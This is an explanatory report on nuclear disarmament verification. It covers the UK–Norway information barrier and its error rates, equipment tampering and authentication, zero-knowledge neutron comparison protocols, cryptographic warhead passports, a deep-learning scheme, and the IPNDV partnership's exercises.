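In the autumn of 2012, the partners took the device to Dounreay, a nuclear site in the north of Scotland, and measured real plutonium in the presence of inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency. The samples weighed hundreds of grams each and covered a range of isotopic ratios. The partners then revised the analysis to improve its accuracy, and in 2014 they tested the new version on internationally recognized standard samples, whose composition is known precisely.

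By 2015, Norway and the United Kingdom had reported that the device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. They used the results to estimate how often it would wrongly pass or fail a sample, but their paper gives neither rate and leaves the details to a series of technical reports. Without those rates, it is hard to judge how far to trust a single light on the device.

Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) later re-examined the data from the plutonium samples in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*. They found a few discrepancies in how the program fits the peaks, and they thought its designers had paid too little attention to background radiation. They also examined whether a host could spoil the result by adding other radioactive sources.

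Two years later, Syed, Hustveit and colleagues tried the same calculation on used reactor fuel, which contains many other radioactive substances (*Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, 2021). The results mostly agreed well with those of an established program called PC-FRAM, although the other substances caused some discrepancies. Both sets of findings are preliminary, and they are closer to self-criticism than to an outside audit because most of the researchers came from institutes that had helped to build the device. Still, the findings identify specific weaknesses that a cheat might exploit.

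Norway and the United Kingdom described the device as a research tool for learning how two sides can build joint confidence in equipment. They did not present it as ready for inspections, and said that several factors would make it difficult to use in practice. In the laboratory, the researchers could tell when the light was wrong because they knew what was in each sample, but inspectors would not have that knowledge about a sealed container.

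### How often would a genuine item fail?

Radioactive decay is random, so repeated measurements of the same object give slightly different results. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real device.

Suppose a treaty sets a maximum ratio of 0.10, the plutonium in a genuine warhead has a true ratio of 0.09, and the measurement has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.01. The warhead is then one standard error below the limit. If the errors follow the usual bell-shaped curve, about 16% of measurements will come out above 0.10, and the light will be red even though the warhead is genuine. With ten such warheads, the number Torland declared in the 2009 exercise, the chance of at least one false red light is about 82%.

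The parties could measure for longer. Random error falls with the square root of the counting time, so measuring four times as long halves the standard error. They could also widen the margin by raising the limit to 0.11. The table shows how each change affects the results for the genuine warhead and for a fake whose plutonium has a ratio of 0.12, which the test should reject.

| Illustrative test | Genuine item (0.09) gets a red light | Fake (0.12) gets a green light |
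|---|---|---|
| Limit 0.10, standard error 0.01 | 16% | 2.3% |
| Limit 0.10, four times as long | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Limit 0.11, original time | 2.3% | 16% |

Raising the limit protects the host from false accusations but makes cheating easier. Measuring for longer helps both sides, but Kütt and Glaser say a typical measurement of this kind takes several hours, so quadrupling it could take most of a day for each container. Measuring for longer also doesn't reduce errors that push the result in the same direction every time, such as those from background radiation or a badly fitted peak.

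Keeping the true ratio secret also makes a red light hard to interpret. Under the original test, a warhead at 0.07 would get a false red light about once in 740 measurements, compared with once in six for a warhead at 0.09. The inspectors cannot calculate the rate for a particular warhead without knowing its ratio, and the host cannot explain a red light by saying that the plutonium is close to the limit without giving away part of the secret. If the measurement were repeated many times, the proportion of red lights would gradually reveal how close the plutonium is to the limit. A treaty would therefore have to set in advance how many repeats to allow and how to treat a mixed result.

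### Who had the equipment last?

All of this assumes honest equipment, but each side has reason to distrust an instrument that the other has supplied.

Certification, in which the host checks the equipment, can involve taking it apart, perhaps without the inspectors present. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, call this a prime opportunity for tampering. Under New START, inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it with an inspector present, and stored it between uses. This access was tolerable because the detectors only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object on a missile or aircraft was not nuclear. Inspectors authenticated them largely by checking that they responded to a test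 source. A device that measures warheads directly would contain far more software, and a host would have much more to gain by altering it.

Vavrek and colleagues showed how small an alteration might be by changing a standard software library in their own gamma-ray detector. During a chosen period, the altered library duplicated 10% of the detector's counts, so a weapon missing a tenth of its nuclear material would have looked complete. The measurement program was unchanged, so an inspector who checked only that program would have found nothing wrong.

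The inspectors could look for such changes after the measurement, but the equipment would then have handled secret data, and the host may refuse to release it. The British–Norwegian design partly solves this by letting inspectors take away every module for examination except the one that processes the data. However, that is the module where a hidden switch would be most useful to a cheat. Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that no barrier from thirty years of research had both satisfied a host enough to allow measurements of classified objects and given inspectors high confidence in the result.

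### Sharing, swapping and publishing the design

Britain and Norway's main remedy was to design the equipment together. They recommend that the parties agree in detail on the data, calculations, hardware and software before anyone builds the device, and plan for its whole life, including storage and transport. Joint design also gives non-weapon states useful work, because they can study how to authenticate electronics without learning anything about warheads. However, the parties cannot tell from a shared design whether the device they are using matches it.

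Random selection, which the teams tried on seals in 2010, helps close that gap. Just before a measurement, the inspectors can ask the host to replace any module of the British–Norwegian device with a spare, and can then examine the removed module.

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, describe a version that protects the host. The inspectors supply n copies of the instrument. The host takes apart and destroys all but two, then uses the other two for the measurements. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance that tampering goes undetected at 2 ÷ [n(n − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies. That formula applies if the inspectors have altered two copies and need both to be kept. A single altered copy among ten would have a 20% chance of being kept, although the host would use it interchangeably with an unaltered one and might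 notice a difference.

Random selection is also reliable only if inspectors keep the chosen items in view afterwards, and in 2010 the Norwegian inspectors lost sight of the seals they had chosen.

Publishing the design lets people outside the two teams look for mistakes. This has already helped, since the 2019 criticisms concerned an algorithm that the partners had put online. Publication also lets a cheat study the algorithm, but a system that was safe only while its design stayed secret would be a poor basis for a treaty. Neither publication nor joint design shows that a particular chip matches the published design.

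Vavrek and colleagues propose testing the finished system instead. Before handing it over, the inspectors run it through a secret, random series of settings and record the results. When the equipment comes back, they repeat the series. Because radiation readings vary randomly, they look for differences too large to be chance. The method detected both kinds of tampering the team tried, including the altered library. It still depends on the inspectors getting the equipment back before the host can undo the change. The team acknowledges that authentication "remains an open problem in arms control".

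### Old chips, or no chips at all

Other researchers have tried to make the equipment so simple that there is little left to hide. Earlier American information barriers were complex. MacArthur's *Technical SoW for the AMS with IB* (2001) specified the Attribute Measurement System for a Pentagon agency, combining gamma-ray and neutron detectors. According to Kütt and Glaser, the system used four computers to collect data on six attributes and a fifth to combine the results, and a successor ran on Windows XP. In *Designing minimum functionality AMS hardware*, Karpius and Williams complained that authentication had been an afterthought in most such systems, which had caused serious practical problems.

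Kütt and Glaser built a barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in current processors, and enthusiasts have mapped its whole circuit. The chip has very little room for a hidden function, and its designers in the 1970s had no reason to plant one, since nobody had yet thought of using it to inspect warheads.

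The program is about 4,000 bytes. It collects 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes, groups them into 12 broad energy bands and compares the result with a template, which is a stored measurement of a trusted object. Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt source 150 times, then another 150 times with a little caesium added, and the computer clearly distinguished the two. They did not use plutonium. With its sodium-iodide detector, the machine could determine whether an object matched the template but could not separate the 642 and 646 keV peaks.

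Using an old chip design does not rule out tampering either. Manufacturers still produce the 6502, so a host could install a new chip with a hidden function and claim that it was old. The machine also needs two modern circuit cards to connect it to the detector. Kütt and Glaser plan to examine the chips with high-resolution X-rays and look for ways to confirm their age.

Kowitt and colleagues, who work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and PNNL, removed the processor. Their 2026 barrier has no software and uses about 500 ordinary electrical components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test separately. The detector's raw signals, which might contain secrets, reach only 15 of these components.

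The device sends pulses of neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive within an agreed interval. Slower neutrons have less energy and arrive later, so a neutron's arrival time indicates its energy. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons at one energy, so fewer neutrons arrive at the corresponding time if the object contains a lot of uranium-235. The device compares that count with the count from an interval in which uranium has no such effect. It displays the counts on a row of lights, so the inspectors see numbers instead of a pass or fail. In the test, a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in front of the object made it harder to infer the object's contents from those numbers.

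In the test at PNNL, the ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235. The difference was six times the combined standard error, far too large to be chance. But these materials are at opposite ends of the enrichment range, and a realistic fake could be much closer to the genuine item. The neutron generator's output also varied by more than 15% on one day, and the result relies on measurements from two steadier days.

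Kowitt and colleagues expect the method to work on plutonium but have not tested this. They also acknowledge that someone could still insert an altered component during manufacture or shipping, and they have not developed a procedure for certifying the device. Their checks cover the circuit board but not the detector, power supply, cables or neutron generator, any of which someone trying to cheat could alter instead.

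Some proposals call for more complex equipment. Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that uses deep learning as part of a zero-knowledge protocol, a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Inspectors would find a trained neural network much harder to check than a 4,000-byte program or a board of resistors.

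## How can inspectors know that the object is a real warhead?

No measurement researchers have tested can prove that the first object a host presents is a real warhead. Inspectors can check whether it has some properties of a warhead, or whether it matches another object they already believe is genuine. Physicists have found ways to make that comparison while revealing almost nothing about either object. Inspectors still need another reason to believe the reference object is genuine, and the best reason so far is where they found it.

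### The right plutonium in the wrong object

Norway and the United Kingdom encountered this initialization problem in their 2009 exercise, although they had not designed the exercise to solve it. The two governments wrote that the green lights and the hosts' papers, which included a partial history of the bomb with dates and signatures, built confidence but were "not definitive proof". They planned to add tests of the plutonium's grade and mass, but thought that even then the device would show only that an object was consistent with a nuclear weapon.

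If Torland, the fictional host, had wanted to keep its bomb, it could have put a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium in the container instead. The light would have been green at every stage, and the inspectors would have followed the lump into the monitored store. Torland would have given up some plutonium and kept a working weapon, which is a small loss for a state with plutonium to spare.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston pointed out in their 2012 conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, that once a host has agreed to a set of thresholds, it knows exactly which diversions the test will miss.

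Testing for more attributes makes a decoy harder to build. If the inspectors also looked for high explosive, for example, Torland would have to pack some around the lump. But Hecla and Danagoulian (2017), in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, observe that the attributes have to be broad to protect the design, so many kinds of hoax can pass. A longer list helps only if nothing simpler than a warhead can meet every item, and a list that strict would come close to describing the warhead.

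### A passport for each warhead

Records of a warhead's history are another partial answer, but the host writes them. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that such records have limited value unless measurements or other evidence support them.

These records would be more useful if the host could not rewrite them later. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) propose a "warhead passport" for a treaty between the United States and Russia. Whenever a warhead is moved, maintained or dismantled, its owner records the date, place, operation and people responsible. The owner keeps the record secret but sends the other country a commitment, a short code computed from it. The code does not reveal the record, but a changed record would no longer match it. Each record also contains the code of the one before, so an altered entry would no longer match the code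 stored in the next.

With each code, the owner sends a mathematical proof that the new record obeys the treaty's rules. In one example, a rail journey between two Russian sites must take 72 to 80 hours. If a blizzard delays the train, Russia has to declare an exception and explain it. At agreed intervals, each country can pick some of the other's codes and ask to see particular entries, such as a location. The formula for computing the codes combines an American and a Russian hash function, so neither country has to trust the other's mathematics.

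The prototype needs about 37 minutes of computing to prove that one update follows the rules, and the other side can check the proof in about a fortieth of a second. Computing time is therefore not a serious obstacle. Norway and four other governments without nuclear weapons helped fund the work.

The proofs show only that the records are consistent, so the records could still be false. Perry and Zhukov rely on the databases that both countries already use to manage their warheads. They argue that keeping a false second set would be dangerous, because a country could lose track of real weapons and satellites might expose the discrepancies. This argument is good for a whole arsenal but weaker for two or three hidden warheads, and Perry and Zhukov expect inspections to remain necessary. With the passport, though, a host that wanted to pass off a decoy would have had to start lying years earlier,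 before it knew which records the other side would ask to see.

### Comparing two warheads without looking at either

Inspectors could also compare the object with a template taken from a trusted reference warhead, which specialists often call the "golden copy". A match would show that nobody had removed plutonium or substituted a cruder object, which is much more than an attribute test can show. However, a measurement detailed enough for this comparison could also reveal the warhead's design.

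In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way to compare the objects without recording the sensitive measurement. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge protocol from cryptography, and their 2012 paper explains it with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts an equal, secret number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both buckets. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob cannot tell what that number was.

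For warheads, the marbles are neutrons. A beam of neutrons passes through the object to an array of detectors, and fewer arrive behind the thicker or denser parts. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out the procedure in detail:

1. The two sides agree on a target, which is the count that each detector would reach with no object in the way. Everyone knows this number.
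2. The host, working alone, exposes each detector to some neutrons in advance. This secret preload equals the target minus the count that a genuine warhead would add at that position.
3. The inspectors choose the angle of the objects and the energy of the beam. The host brings one set of preloaded detectors for each object, including the reference warhead.
4. The inspectors decide at random which set goes behind which object.
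5. The beam passes through each object, while both sides check its strength with their own instruments.
6. The inspectors read the totals. If all of them are close to the target, the objects match.

The detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid, with no electronics for anyone to tamper with. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so those from a second exposure add to those from the first.

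As an illustration, suppose the target is 5,000 neutron counts, as in simulations by Glaser and Goldston (2015). Counts vary randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected count, or about 71 here. If a genuine warhead adds 2,000 counts at one position, the host preloads 3,000. A decoy that adds 10% less brings the total to 4,800, 2.8 standard deviations too low. A genuine warhead would fall that low about once in 400 measurements. With four times as many neutrons, the shortfall would be 800 and the standard deviation 141, so chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

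A dishonest host could try to hide the shortfall by preparing a preload of 3,200 to suit the decoy. The random pairing in step 4 is meant to defeat this.

| Illustrative preload | Expected total behind the genuine reference (adds 2,000) | Expected total behind the decoy (adds 1,800) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000, made for the genuine warhead | 5,000 | 4,800 |
| 3,200, made for the decoy | 5,200 | 5,000 |

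If the inspectors happen to pair the decoy with its own preload, both totals look right, but if they swap the preloads, both are wrong. A cheat therefore has a 50% chance of escaping detection each time, and about a 3% chance of escaping it five times in a row.

Testing more objects at once also helps. Philippe and colleagues consider ten objects, including the reference, and a test that misses 10% of mismatches. A host whose nine other objects are all decoys has a 10% chance of a lucky pairing. In the other 90% of cases, the test misses the mismatch 10% of the time, so the host's overall chance of escape is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 19%. They suggest that this might be low enough to deter cheating, and further rounds would reduce it.

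### Why the total reveals nothing

A genuine warhead brings every detector to an average of 5,000 counts, whether it added 2,000 or 1,000 at that detector's position. The inspectors could get the same result by exposing an empty detector to the beam, so they learn nothing about the warhead from it.

The random scatter in the totals must also reveal nothing about the warhead. If the host could set the preload to exactly 3,000, all the variation in the total would come from the 2,000 neutrons that passed through the warhead, and the total's standard deviation would be about 45 instead of 71. An inspector who saw enough totals could then work out the secret number. The host avoids this by making the preload with real neutrons, whose count also varies randomly. The variances of independent counts add up, so 3,000 and 2,000 give 5,000, the same as with no object present. Because the sum of two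 independent Poisson variables is also a Poisson variable, the total's distribution depends only on the public target.

For the same purpose, the host in the 2012 design would start two matching detectors at the same random value between 0 and 7, and the count would return to 0 after 7. A detector that started at 5 and added 4 would show 1. Because every starting value was equally likely, every final value was too, so the inspectors could learn nothing from a single detector. They would look only at the difference between the two final values.

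### Cubes of steel and aluminium

Philippe and colleagues tested the idea at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. In place of a warhead, they arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in a pattern and hid them under an aluminium hood. Seven bubble detectors stood in a row behind it. The team used ten exposures of about four minutes each to build up a target of about 1,200 bubbles per detector. They then repeated the test with the original pattern and four altered ones.

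| Pattern under the hood | Chance that a genuine object would differ from the target at least this much |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Reversed from left to right | Less than 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| One steel cube removed | About 3 in 10 quadrillion |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The matching object gave no sign of its pattern. Three of the altered objects were obvious, but the fourth was not, and it would have passed under a treaty that rejected objects only below 1% to spare honest hosts from false accusations. The researchers recommend a tighter criterion or repeated testing for a difference of that size.

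The experiment supports the physics of the method better than its use in an inspection. It used one angle, one beam energy and no nuclear material. Every object was measured with detectors preloaded for the reference, so the experiment did not test the random pairing. The scatter was also larger than in the ideal case, partly because the team had calculated the preloads from a limited number of measurements of the reference. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that this extra scatter could leak information if inspectors measured many genuine items. A host could reduce the scatter by measuring the reference for longer beforehand.

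### Telling one isotope from another

Fast neutrons show an object's shape well, but Hecla and Danagoulian argue that they distinguish poorly between heavy elements. Most of these elements scatter fast neutrons in almost the same way, so a host might replace weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium or depleted uranium undetected. Philippe and colleagues propose repeating the comparison at other neutron energies to catch such substitutions, but their experiment did not do this.

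A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) focused on isotopes instead. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016) described a scan that would show both shape and isotopic composition, with the information scrambled physically, without software. Danagoulian later acknowledged, in the paper with Hecla, that the system was not fully zero-knowledge and that hosts would have to check carefully what it revealed.

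Hecla and Danagoulian's own design uses slow neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at its own set of energies. The host hides the pit's shape with a solid mask. Along every line of the beam, the thickness of the mask is

mask thickness = D − pit thickness

where D is the same everywhere. The mask is thin where the pit is thick, so together they look like a flat plate. The host keeps the mask in an opaque box and can vary its composition to hide the isotopes in the pit. In simulations, 100,000 neutrons were enough to expose a pit of reactor-grade plutonium, and the image of a genuine pit with its mask was statistically the same as that of a plate. The inspectors could still learn an upper limit on the pit's mass, but a host could add enough material to the mask to make that limit useless. A single view cannot rule out a different shape with the same thickness along the beam, so the inspectors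 would need several views, each possibly with its own mask.

The neutron device without a processor that Kowitt and colleagues described in 2026 is part of this research. Enriched uranium served as the golden copy and depleted uranium as the hoax. The foil of undisclosed thickness replaced the shaped mask. Both sides would watch as the reference and then the candidate were measured in the same way behind the same foil, and would compare the results using a test agreed in advance. The device could detect the wrong isotope, but Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tried it on an object of the right material and the wrong shape. They also warn that their flat plates were much simpler than a warhead, and that small differences in how the two objects are positioned in the beam could make a genuine warhead fail.

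### A neural network in place of the template

The deep-learning proposal from the China Institute of Atomic Energy would not use a reference warhead. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) argues that inspectors cannot be sure such a warhead is genuine, that it may leak secrets, and that it is useful only for verifying warheads of the same design.

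In their scheme, neutrons from an external source cause fission in the warhead's uranium. The neutrons that come out pass through a polyethylene wall with 400 holes, 60% of which the host has filled in a secret random pattern. The wall scrambles the image before it reaches an array of bubble detectors. A neural network trained on simulated examples then classifies the scrambled image as coming from a genuine warhead or not. The wall is similar to one that another Chinese researcher, Yan Jie, proposed in 2017 for use with a template.

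The network learned to reject simulated warheads with a much lower enrichment or with several kilograms of uranium missing. But when the researchers gave it loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead, it classified them as a true warhead. They regard this as a success, because it shows that the network's result depends only on whether there is enough material for a chain reaction, and not on the secret design. This is a serious limitation for the initialization problem, however, because the scheme is really an attribute test, and Torland's lump would pass it.

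The two sides would train the network on examples built from data that the host declares about its nuclear material, but those data may themselves be secret. All the results come from simulations, and the paper does not state how often the network was wrong.

### How secrets could still leak

In September 2014, a panel at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, spent a day looking for problems in the protocol of Glaser, Barak and Goldston. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) report in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that the panel liked the inspectors' last-minute choice and thought it could be useful with other kinds of detector. Its main worry about secrecy was that the protocol protects the host only when everything goes right.

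For example, suppose that a genuine warhead adds 2,000 counts at one position and 1,000 at a thicker one, so preloads of 3,000 and 4,000 bring each total to 5,000. If the beam is 10% too strong, the totals become 5,200 and 5,100, and the inspectors can see which part is thicker. If the beam fails completely, they see the preloads. A slightly misaligned object produces a similar error, with too many neutrons on one side of each edge and too few on the other. Errors too small to notice in one test could build up over many tests.

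A decoy that fails the test also reveals part of the preload, which Philippe and colleagues see as a possible deterrent to cheating. But this makes the equipment difficult to check. Inspectors would want to watch it reject a known fake, because otherwise the host might be showing them empty containers and evenly exposed detectors, but that demonstration could expose the preload. Marleau and colleagues suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that nobody knows which position each came from, although they are not sure that the spread of the counts would be safe to reveal.

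Hosts therefore need a way to measure a leak. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, propose to calculate how much closer a measurement brings the inspector's beliefs to the truth. For a single warhead with a particular secret property, the amount learned, in bits, is

log₂ (probability given to the true value afterwards ÷ probability given to it before)

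If an inspector gives the true value a 1 in 8 chance before the measurement and a 1 in 2 chance afterward, the inspector has learned log₂ 4, or 2 bits. An inspector who becomes convinced of a wrong value gets a negative score, whereas the usual measure, based on uncertainty alone, would count that as learning.

The average amount an inspector learns about the secret property over many measurements has two parts. "Natural" learning depends on how closely the data follow the secret property, and the host can calculate it without knowing anything about the inspector. "Corrective" learning depends on how wrong the inspector's expectations were, which the host can only guess. The natural part is therefore a minimum, and there is no general maximum. In the ideal form of the neutron protocol, both parts are zero because the inspectors know in advance what totals a genuine warhead will produce. A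 host could use this measure to compare that ideal with a real beam that is slightly too strong.

### Where does the reference warhead come from?

Marleau and colleagues' most basic objection is that even if the equipment worked perfectly, the protocol would show only that the objects are identical, and they could all be empty containers. The panel saw no way to avoid needing at least one warhead that the inspectors already trust.

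Hecla and Danagoulian propose taking the reference warhead from a deployed missile. Inspectors would arrive at a missile base without warning and pick a warhead at random. Both sides would then guard it on the way to the dismantlement plant, where it would serve as the reference. They argue that a country would not arm its deployed missiles with fakes because it relies on them to deter attack. This military logic, rather than any detector measurement, provides the strongest evidence of authenticity that anyone has suggested.

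A host that expected the visit might still have put a decoy on a missile. Both groups therefore recommend comparing warheads taken from several missiles. The host would then have to weaken much of its own force with decoys to be confident of cheating undetected.

The method is less convincing for weapons that are not on duty. A bomb in a depot provides no day-to-day deterrence, and a retired type may have no deployed examples left. Torland, which had only ten bombs left, might have had no suitable reference to offer. Inspectors would need a separate reference for each design and would have to guard each one until dismantlement ended, because the reference must be present at every comparison. They would also need the kind of access to bases that American and Russian inspectors had under New START but have since lost.

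Norway and the United Kingdom called the role of countries without nuclear weapons in solving the initialization problem "unclear". Zero-knowledge methods ought to help, because if a measurement reveals nothing, Norway could attend it without breaching the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Marleau and colleagues point out that in cryptography a zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who made the random choices. Anyone who reads the results later has to consider that the two sides may have staged them. If American and Russian inspectors checked each other's warheads this way, their records would not be proof for Norway, which would need its own inspectors there to choose the missile and the detectors.

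## What have the larger partnerships added?

Britain and Norway followed one bomb through an imaginary plant. Later partnerships extended the research to the other stages a weapon passes through, to the warheads a country keeps, and to multinational inspection teams. They also gave experts from about 30 countries some practice in the subject. They have not solved the initialization problem, and none of their exercises has involved dismantling a real warhead.

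### A partnership led from Washington

The IPNDV, the largest of these partnerships, grew out of a study by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the private Washington organization. Corey Hinderstein ran the study and later became a senior official at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads. In *Acting Principal Deputy Administrator Corey Hinderstein Remarks at the International Partnership*, Hinderstein (2024) recalled that more than 40 experts worked on the study with the American, British, Norwegian and Swedish governments. She said the British–Norwegian work was a main reason the study focused so much on non-weapon states. The study's reports, published in July 2014, recommended that countries start working together on the gaps in verification.

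The US State Department announced the partnership with NTI that December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted at the time that the announcement came a few days before American diplomats were due at a conference in Vienna on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, after the United States had stayed away from the previous two. Officials from more than 25 countries attended the first meeting, in Washington. According to NTI's *More than 25 States Attend Inaugural Meeting of International Partnership*, 23 of those countries were non-weapon states. NTI has helped to lead the partnership since. It also wrote many of the public accounts of the exercises, so its favourable assessments are of work it helped to organize.

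By 2024 the partnership had 30 member countries as well as the European Union, according to *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024), a paper by Switzerland and the United States for a meeting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members. Three of the 30 are nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the United Kingdom and France. Half of the 30 belong to NATO. The others include Brazil, Indonesia, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Mexico and Nigeria.

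Russia and China never joined. They attended the first phase, from 2015 to 2017, as observers, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions*, and took no part in the second. The partnership therefore cannot find out whether either country would accept the methods it develops. China told the treaty's members in 2025 that specific measures "should be negotiated and agreed upon by relevant parties", which suggests that it would not feel bound by a toolkit other countries had prepared.

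The work has gone through three phases. In the first, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom led a working group on the aims of verification, Australia and Poland led the on-site inspection group, and Sweden and the United States led the technology group. The second phase, in 2018 and 2019, covered declarations, reductions in arsenals and practical trials. The third began in 2020 and soon moved online because of the pandemic. Hinderstein said the members had written more than 60 papers by mid-2024.

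It is unclear whether the partnership is still active and funded in late 2026, or whether its fourth phase has begun. Its members planned to finish the third phase at the end of 2025 and hoped to start the fourth in early 2026. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026*, published in March 2026, describes the work as continuing, but the latest meeting it records took place in Oslo in June 2025. At that meeting, members revised papers on confidence and irreversibility and listed ideas for more work, including exercises on transporting warheads. In April 2026, Mayhew and colleagues were still recommending that governments support the partnership.

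The biggest doubt is whether the United States will continue its support. Hinderstein said in 2024 that her agency looked forward to "sustaining and even growing" its involvement, but she was speaking for the Biden administration. In December 2025 the United States and Russia cast the only two votes against a new UN expert group on the same subject.

### Fourteen steps from the missile to final disposal

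The first phase produced a model that divides the end of a weapon's life into 14 steps. *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* (Dunn, 2017) sets out the sequence, which assumes that the host makes a declaration at every step. The table groups the steps by the inspectors' main task.

| Steps | What the host does | What inspectors need to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Takes the weapon off its missile or aircraft and stores it at the base | The weapon matches the declaration and now has a tag and seals |
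| 3–5 | Moves it to long-term storage, keeps it there, then takes it to the dismantlement plant | The same container arrives each time, unopened |
| 6–7 | Stores it at the plant, then moves it to the dismantlement area | The container holds nuclear material, as declared, and nobody has swapped it |
| 8 | Separates the nuclear material from the explosive | Nothing leaves the area except in declared containers |
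| 9–10 | Moves the separated parts into storage at the plant | Each container holds the declared part |
| 11–14 | Takes the parts to other sites, stores them under monitoring and finally disposes of them | The parts stay in custody until the host can no longer use them in a weapon |

The British–Norwegian exercises roughly covered steps 6 to 10, which the partnership calls its basic dismantlement scenario. The earlier steps matter for the initialization problem. If inspectors start at step 6, the host has already had the object alone at the base, on the road and in storage, and could have substituted a decoy. Starting at step 1 lets them watch the weapon come off a deployed missile, which makes a decoy unlikely. However, the seals then have to last through steps 2 to 5, and a retired weapon may wait a long time for dismantlement.

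The last steps deal with the pit, which may still be whole when the host declares the weapon dismantled. Norway has done much of the partnership's work on this. Hege Schultz Heireng, an adviser at the Norwegian radiation authority, presented a paper on irreversibility to the members in 2017 and then joined the group on reductions. She explains in NTI's *IPNDV Experts Tackle 14 Steps of Disarmament Lifecycle, Test Theories and Methods* that countries agree irreversibility is important but disagree on what it means. Her group wanted to make the idea practical, especially for step 14, because inspectors need to know what condition the plutonium must be in before they can stop monitoring it.

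### Talking through an inspection

Members of the three working groups spent 27 June 2017 talking through steps 6 to 10. They imagined a multinational team inspecting the first of many weapons at a plant, where each weapon would take 14 working days. The organizers asked how the team would carry out each task and provided a list of technologies to choose from. Advisers from nuclear-weapon states were available to answer questions.

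The inspectors in this scenario saw only closed containers. The options for checking a container on arrival included radio tags, three-dimensional scans, laser surveillance and motion sensors. The participants broadly agreed on a simpler method, using tags and seals with a unique identifier to show later that it was the same container. But they warned that safety rules could exclude some electronic tags and seals, because a device that puts energy into a container holding a nuclear weapon is a hazard.

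The larger partnerships expected inspectors to be more confident about plutonium than about uranium. Plutonium emits neutrons that pass through a good deal of packaging. Highly enriched uranium emits very few neutrons, and its main gamma rays are easy to block. Inspectors may therefore have to send neutrons or gamma rays into the container and measure what comes out. For safety reasons, a host will hesitate to allow that while the weapon still contains explosive.

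The explosive was even harder to detect, because it is not radioactive and consists of the same common elements as many plastics. The participants thought that instruments could show that explosive might be present in a container, though with limited sensitivity. They also suggested considering whether inspectors needed to monitor it at all. Dropping that monitoring would be a large concession, because dismantlement in this scenario means separating the explosive from the nuclear material, and it would be easier to use a plain lump of plutonium as a decoy.

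Dunn reports the group's conclusion that existing ideas "provide a path forward that should make possible" dismantlement under multinational monitoring. This was the judgment of knowledgeable people after a day's discussion. The organizers had told them to assume that the host would cooperate fully and that the inspectors had already authenticated their equipment, which set aside two of the worst difficulties. The group noted that the measuring techniques still needed testing outside the laboratory and that information barriers needed more work. It also asked for more research on templates and on how to handle all the data that an inspection produces.

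The participants accepted that some uncertainty was unavoidable, because inspectors could not watch the weapon being dismantled. They proposed treating the checks as a system in which one method makes up for the limits of another. For example, a portal detector at the door can catch what a weak seal on a window misses. The approach works less well against a problem none of the checks can detect, such as a decoy the host substituted before step 6.

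Later tabletop exercises covered other parts of the sequence. One in Utrecht, during the second phase, dealt with questions that run across all 14 steps. Another, JUNEX 22, brought more than 50 people from 19 countries to Brussels in June 2022 for the partnership's first in-person meeting in over two years. According to NTI, teams played hosts and inspectors in a fictional nuclear-weapon state and worked out how to check warheads before transport, on arrival at a long-term store and during storage. The Canadian government paid for three animated films showing the players what each stage would look like. Such exercises are useful for finding missing procedures, but they cannot test whether equipment such as seals and detectors will work.

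### Looking for warheads the host has not declared

The larger partnerships have worked on checking both what specialists call a declaration's correctness, meaning that everything on the list is as described, and its completeness, meaning that the host has left nothing off. In the British–Norwegian exercises, the host, Torland, declared that it had ten bombs, and nobody had to check whether it had more.

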